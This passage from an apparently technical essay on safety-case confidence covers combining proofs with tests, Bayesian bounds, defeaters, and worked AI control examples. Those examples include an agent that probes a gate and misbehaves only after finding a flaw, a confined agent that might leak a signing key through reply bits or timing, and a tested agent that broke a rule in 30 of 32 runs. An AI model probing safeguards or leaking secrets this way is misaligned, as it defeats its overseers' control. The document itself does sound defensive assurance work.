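This treats 0.003 as certain, although it is only a 95% confidence limit. The limit means that a system with a failure rate above 0.003 would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 5% chance that the rate is above 0.003, because that probability also depends on how plausible high rates were before testing. A reviewer who still reads the confidence level as a probability should at least count the remaining 5% as certain failure, which raises u to about 0.053 and the total to about 0.0026.

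A stricter confidence level gives a better result. At 99.9% confidence, the limit on the failure rate rises to 0.0069, but only 0.1% counts as certain failure, so the total is about 0.0004. For n clean tests, the best level is roughly 1 − 1/n, which is 99.9% for 1,000 tests.

| What the tests show if the assumptions fail | u | Limit on the total |
|---|---|---|
| A failure rate of at most 0.003, treated as certain | 0.003 | 0.00015 |
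| The same rate, with 5% doubt counted as failure | 0.053 | 0.0026 |
| A rate of at most 0.0069, with 0.1% doubt counted as failure | 0.0079 | 0.0004 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.05 |

The last row applies if the tests stop being representative when the assumptions fail. For example, if an attacker can break an assumption with an input that no tester tried, the 1,000 clean tests are irrelevant.

Changing the proved bound barely affects the total. If a better proof reduced b from one in a million to zero, the total in the first row would fall from 0.000151 to 0.000150, and making b ten times as large would raise it only to 0.00016. Raising p from 95% to 99%, by contrast, would reduce the total to 0.000031.

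In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) analysed the case in which u is 1. If an expert claims that a system's probability of failure is at most y, and has doubt x about that claim, the expert should then put the probability of failure at no more than x + y − xy. To show that this probability is below 1 in 1,000, an expert who claims 1 in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in the claim. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, an expert needs more than 99.999% confidence, which Bloomfield and colleagues thought real experts would never express.

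They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety function from a European nuclear research project. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once in 100 demands, but their judgements implied an average failure probability of about 1 in 100 because they allowed a small chance that the rate was much higher.

### Two arguments for one claim

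A developer can give two independent arguments, called legs, instead of one. In *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this to the saying that two heads are better than one. A British defence standard suggested using a logical proof as one leg and statistical testing as the other. If the doubts about the two legs are independent, the remaining doubt is their product, so two legs with 12% doubt each would leave 1.4%.

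This calculation applies only if each leg could support the whole claim on its own. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) calls such arguments "alternative" and contrasts them with "complementary" ones, where each part supports only some of the claim. On the server with the signing key, the tests of the filter support a premise of the counting proof, so the tests and the proof are complementary. A flaw in either defeats the argument, so we add the doubts instead of multiplying them.

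In *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, Littlewood and Wright (2007) modelled two alternative arguments, or legs, for the claim that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The test leg consists of 4,602 tests without a failure and an oracle, which judges whether each result is correct. The proof leg shows that the system meets its specification. Littlewood and Wright conservatively assumed that a wrong oracle passes every test and that any system can satisfy a wrong specification, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the remaining doubt.

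In their most favourable example, each leg alone leaves a doubt of 12%, and both together leave 4.5%. This is a large improvement, but it is still about three times the 1.4% obtained by multiplying the two doubts.

The example also depends on an unusual assumption that the correctness of the specification and that of the oracle are negatively associated. The text describes the association as positive, but under the listed probabilities the oracle is wrong in 62% of cases where the specification is right and in only 29% of cases where the specification is wrong. If the association were positive and equally strong, the same formula would give a remaining doubt of about 9%.

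In another example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, and the proof leg never errs if the specification is right. The final doubt is 0.022% if the oracle is always right when the specification is wrong, but 9.8%, more than 400 times as much, if the oracle is always wrong in those cases. Such shared mistakes are likely when the same people write the specification and design the oracle. In an AI safety case, if the definition of harm leaves out customer records, both the proof and the program that judges test replies may miss a leak of those records.

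Clean tests can even reduce confidence. In a case that Littlewood and Wright found by numerical search, 17,921 clean tests lower an expert's confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. The expert expected about seven failures, so seeing none raises their probability that the oracle is faulty from 0.6% to 47%. Few real experts would hold exactly these beliefs, but a developer whose automated judge flags far fewer replies than expected should check the judge before treating the result as evidence of safety.

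Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, recommend multiplying the doubts left by two lines of evidence only if a separate claim that the two are independent has support. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis, which examines a program without running it, gives 90%. Multiplying the doubts of 5% and 10% leaves 0.5% doubt, or 99.5% confidence. Without independence, the combined confidence is still at least that of the stronger line of evidence, here 95%.

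They then multiply this by 90% confidence that the legs are diverse and independent enough, which gives 89.5%. That is less than the 95% from testing alone, so the calculation treats any lack of independence as if it destroyed the whole argument. If the legs merely overlap, a reviewer can still rely on the 95% from testing.

### Components simple enough to be perfect

Separate safety systems often fail in the same difficult situations, so multiplying their failure probabilities is usually wrong. Littlewood and Rushby describe an exception in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim it was all correct. The backup is hard-wired and much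 simpler, so it may be "perfect", meaning no design fault will ever make it fail dangerously.

Let P_A be the probability that the complex system fails on a given demand, and P_B the probability that the simple one is imperfect. The argument has three steps:

1. If the simple system is perfect, the two together cannot fail.
2. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever the complex one does.
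3. A flaw in the simple system is a permanent feature of its design. Knowing that the flaw exists does not change the chance that the complex system fails on this demand.

The combined probability of failure is therefore at most P_A × P_B. If the complex system fails once in 1,000 demands and the simple one has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the limit is 1 in 100,000.

Both systems may share a fault, such as a mistaken safety requirement. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for shared faults, which gives C + P_A × P_B. They suggest setting C to 1 in 100,000, the lowest value that British nuclear guidance recommends claiming for such faults. The limit in the example then doubles to 2 in 100,000.

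A component with a valid proof may still be imperfect, because its specification may be wrong. A reviewer's beliefs about the two systems may also be linked. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 90% chance that the developers did well, with P_A = 0.0001 and P_B = 0.001, and a 10% chance that they did badly, with P_A = 0.01 and P_B = 0.1. Multiplying the averages gives about 0.000012, but the average of the products is about 0.0001, more than eight times as high.

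Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, return to this problem of linked beliefs. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, consider a "quasi-perfect" component instead of requiring exact perfection.

When the complex system is an AI agent and the simple one is a gate around it, the third step fails if the agent probes the gate and misbehaves only after finding a flaw. The agent's good record behind a sound gate is then no evidence of how it would behave behind a flawed one. The safe limit is C + P_B, which raises the total in the example from 0.00002 to about 0.01. A reviewer can multiply by P_A only with good reason to think the agent doesn't search for flaws.

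### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reviewers could use Bayes' rule to combine a proof and a test record exactly if they could say how likely every possible failure rate was before the tests, but few can. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to state only a few beliefs, such as 95% confidence that the failure rate is zero. The analyst considers every prior distribution that fits these beliefs, updates each one with the test results and reports the most pessimistic conclusion.

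*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) developed the approach for an expert who makes a single claim. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) used it to combine evidence that software has no faults with evidence about how often it fails.

If the probability of perfection is θ and the system has passed n independent tests, the chance that the next use fails is at most the largest value, over all failure rates q, of

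(1 − θ) q(1 − q)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − q)ⁿ).

For θ = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the worst failure rate is about 1 in 1,000 and the limit is about 0.000019. If the proof allows one failure in a million uses instead of none, the limit is about 0.00002, one-twentieth of the 0.0004 that the basic rule gave for the same evidence. The limit is much lower because a system with a high failure rate would almost certainly have failed a test, and a system with a very low rate adds little risk.

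Believing that a system is perfect matters even more over long periods. After 1,000 clean tests, an observer with no prior opinion should give the system only about a 0.1% chance of getting through another million uses without failure, while a reviewer who was 95% sure beforehand that it was perfect should give it at least a 95% chance.

However, passing the tests does not raise that guaranteed 95%, because an imperfect system may fail too rarely for the tests to detect. In *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues study how failure-free operation should change the belief that a system is perfect.

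The method still needs representative tests and a reliable oracle, even if the proof does not apply. The formula above also assumes independent tests. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) avoids this assumption by including the reviewer's doubts about independence in the calculation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines when wrongly assuming independence makes a supposedly conservative claim too optimistic.

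Treating related test runs as independent can make the upper limit on a violation rate much too low. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 test runs in which an AI agent never broke a certain rule. If all the runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate would be 0.66%. But the runs were four attempts at each of 114 tasks, and treating the tasks as the independent units raises the limit to 2.6%.

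### Looking for defeaters

All of these formulas depend on someone's confidence in the assumptions, which nobody can derive from the proof. Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and reviewing safety cases, Assurance 2.0, therefore puts the search for defeaters (reasons the argument might be wrong) ahead of the calculation. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses a case by its logic, its probability of being right, its resistance to challenge and the risks that remain.

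Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a decoder that recovers 4 bits from a reply meant to carry at most 3. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't support the claim, for instance because the tests used an earlier version of the filter. A review for defeaters can proceed as follows:

1. For every step in the argument, reviewers write down what would make it fail.
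2. They compare how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false.
3. The developer refutes each defeater, changes the system or the argument to remove it, or records it as a remaining doubt and explains why the risk is negligible.
4. A separate team may write a countercase, an argument that the main claim is false.

The case passes when none of the remaining credible doubts would change its conclusion. Reviewers also have to consider small doubts together, since ten may be tolerable when a hundred would not be.

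For the second step, Bloomfield and Rushby mention a measure that compares the probability of the evidence e if the claim c is true with its probability if c is false:

(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c)).

The score is near 1 for strong evidence and near 0 for weak evidence. If 10,000 tests find no failures, the evidence that the filter never fails scores almost exactly 1 when the alternative is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but only 0.05 when the alternative is a rate of 1 in 100,000.

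The list of defeaters may be incomplete, which weakens this approach. In one example, Bloomfield and Rushby could not show that they had identified every source of doubt, so they added a placeholder for "other doubts" and marked the step as inductive. A long search that finds nothing is the same kind of evidence as a clean test record, and its value depends on how likely the search was to find a real flaw.

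### Putting numbers on an AI safety case

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model could not give dangerous help with cyberattacks. One small fragment of the argument had seven parts, all of which had to be true. They calculated that 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each part. They doubted that developers could reach such levels, especially for claims about the future.

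To make the estimates easier to reproduce, they replaced the experts with language models in a variation of the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting expert judgements. This makes the process more transparent, but models trained on similar text may share the same mistakes, just as a specification and an oracle can.

Part of the case claimed that the developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. This required the developer to detect a new attack within a day (48% confidence), revise the safety case within five days (81%) and take the system offline within one more day (56%). Multiplying these confidence levels gives 21.8%. Adding the doubts about each step instead gives more than 100%, which leaves no confidence in the claim.

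Bloomfield and Rushby later concluded that multiplication is exactly right here, because each estimate assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. They no longer recommend either calculation as a general rule, since both ignore how the parts of an argument relate.

Some researchers distrust such numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a review by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods of calculating confidence and got implausible results from all of them by altering the inventors' own examples. Barrett and colleagues also found it hard to produce credible numbers, but the attempt helped them improve the safety case. For example, a developer can use rough estimates to decide which defeaters to investigate first, based on how likely each is to be real, how much it would damage the argument and how much work it would take to resolve.

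### Recording what each kind of evidence establishes

In October 2026, Huang proposed a ledger that keeps different kinds of evidence separate. Each entry names the system, the requirement and the type of claim:

- An exact claim covers every run of the system under stated assumptions.
- A suite claim reports a count on a named set of tests.
- A risk bound limits the probability of a violation with a stated confidence.
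- A descriptive claim reports a measurement that guarantees nothing.

The ledger then marks each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Huang tried it on the same 456 runs, in which an AI agent handled customers of a simulated telephone company. One rule forbade the agent to restore a phone line after seeing a record that the contract had ended. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark scored 22 of those 30 as successes.

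If a gate blocks the forbidden action, the safety case can claim that the rule holds without exception, provided that every relevant call passes through the gate and the record it checks is still current when the call runs. But this claim applies only to the system with the gate. It also doesn't establish that the system never restores a line whose contract has really ended, because the company's record may be wrong and none of the methods checks the contract itself.

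Risk bounds for several rules can be combined without assuming independence. The chance of breaking at least one rule is at most the sum of the individual bounds, and the chances that the bounds are wrong also add up. If ten rules each have a bound of 0.1% at 99.5% confidence, the combined bound is 1% at 95% confidence. A claim about results on a test suite can be included in this sum only with an argument that the tests represent real use. Results from deliberate attacks likewise need an argument that they extend to ordinary use.

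Two sources that agree are not always independent evidence. A monitor trained on the benchmark's verdicts detected 161 of the 231 runs that the benchmark marked as failures, but none of the 30 forbidden restorations. It had learned to reproduce the benchmark's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. No method found a problem in 49 of the runs, and Huang does not treat this as evidence that they were safe. The ledger also omits any requirement that nobody has written down.

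### What red-teaming adds to a bound

When a safety case contains a proof, red-teamers can attack the proof's assumptions. They should know the proof well enough to focus on what it doesn't cover, such as the timing of replies or a maintenance account. Barrett and colleagues recommend including people from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

A developer can estimate how much an unsuccessful search should reduce doubt by planting leaks for the team to find. Suppose reviewers think there is a 10% chance of a hidden leak, and the team finds nine out of ten planted ones. If the team finds no real leak, the reviewers should lower their estimate to about 1%. This assumes that real leaks are no harder to find than planted ones, which is optimistic for kinds of leak that nobody has thought of.

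Red-teamers can also measure how much harm would follow if an assumption failed, which is the u in the basic rule. To do this, they should break an assumption on purpose, for example by switching off the filter, and see whether other safeguards prevent harm. Testing the intact system is a poor way to measure u because it mostly covers the case that the proof already covers.

It may also be possible to compare test results directly with the bound, for example, when both limit the number of bits in a reply. The table shows what a developer can conclude.

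| Test result | What it means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above the bound, by more than chance or measurement error can explain | The proof, an assumption or the software is wrong | Stop relying on the bound until someone finds the cause |
| Near the bound | The bound is almost tight for the tested attacker | Base the safety claim on the bound, and change the design if the bound is too high |
| Far below the bound | The bound is loose, the tests missed something, or both | Claim only what the bound supports, and look for a better proof or stronger attacks |

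The last row describes the gap between proved and measured privacy loss in differential privacy. If the claim requires a lower limit than the proved one, the developer has to present the claim as supported by testing.

### A worked argument for a confined agent

Suppose an AI agent checks software for a company's customers and returns one of 8 fixed verdicts. Its server also holds a random 128-bit key used to sign the company's internal records. The agent can send only a 3-bit number to a separate device, which turns it into a verdict. The device sends one verdict a minute by its own clock, sending a default verdict if the agent supplies no number. After ten verdicts, the device stops until staff replace the key.

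The claim is that someone who sees all ten verdicts has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of guessing the key in one try.

| Step | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the first verdict, every possible key is equally likely from an outsider's point of view. | Assumed | The design and records of the random generator |
| 2. The device's program can send only 8 verdicts and stops after ten. | Proved | A machine-checked proof that covers every state of the program |
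| 3. The real device behaves as the proof describes. | Measured | Tests of all 8 numbers at each of the ten positions, and an inspection of the hardware |
| 4. The agent cannot affect when verdicts leave. | Measured | The timing of 10,000 verdicts while the agent tries to delay them |
| 5. Nothing else about the key reaches an outsider. | Assumed | A red-team search of logs, accounts, power use and network traffic that found no leak |
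| 6. Ten verdicts raise the chance of guessing the key to at most 2⁻⁹⁸. | Proved | The counting proof, if steps 1 to 5 hold |
| 7. If a known kind of leak occurs, staff replace the key before anyone can use it. | Measured | 1,000 trials in which testers opened a leak on purpose and staff replaced the key in time |

Steps 1 to 6 support the claim, and step 7 limits the harm if one of the first five is false. Suppose reviewers are 99% sure that steps 1 to 5 all hold. They allow a 0.9% chance that the system has a known kind of leak like those in the trials, and a 0.1% chance that it has a flaw of a kind nobody has considered. The 1,000 clean trials limit the chance of failure for known leaks to 0.0079, as in the basic example, but give no limit for an unknown kind of flaw. The total is therefore at most

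0.99 × 2⁻⁹⁸ + 0.009 × 0.0079 + 0.001 × 1 ≈ 0.0011.

This is about a million times the objective, although the proved part contributes only about 3 × 10⁻³⁰. The developer can claim that, if steps 1 to 5 hold, the chance is below one in a billion, but must report the 1% doubt about those steps separately. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly distinguish a probability that is part of the claim from reviewers' confidence in the argument for that claim.

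Whoever approves the system then has to decide whether an overall limit of about 1 in 900 is acceptable for this key. If it isn't, cutting the number of verdicts from 8 to 4 would make no noticeable difference. Moving the key to a machine the agent cannot read could help much more, because an unknown path out of the agent's server would no longer be enough to expose the key.
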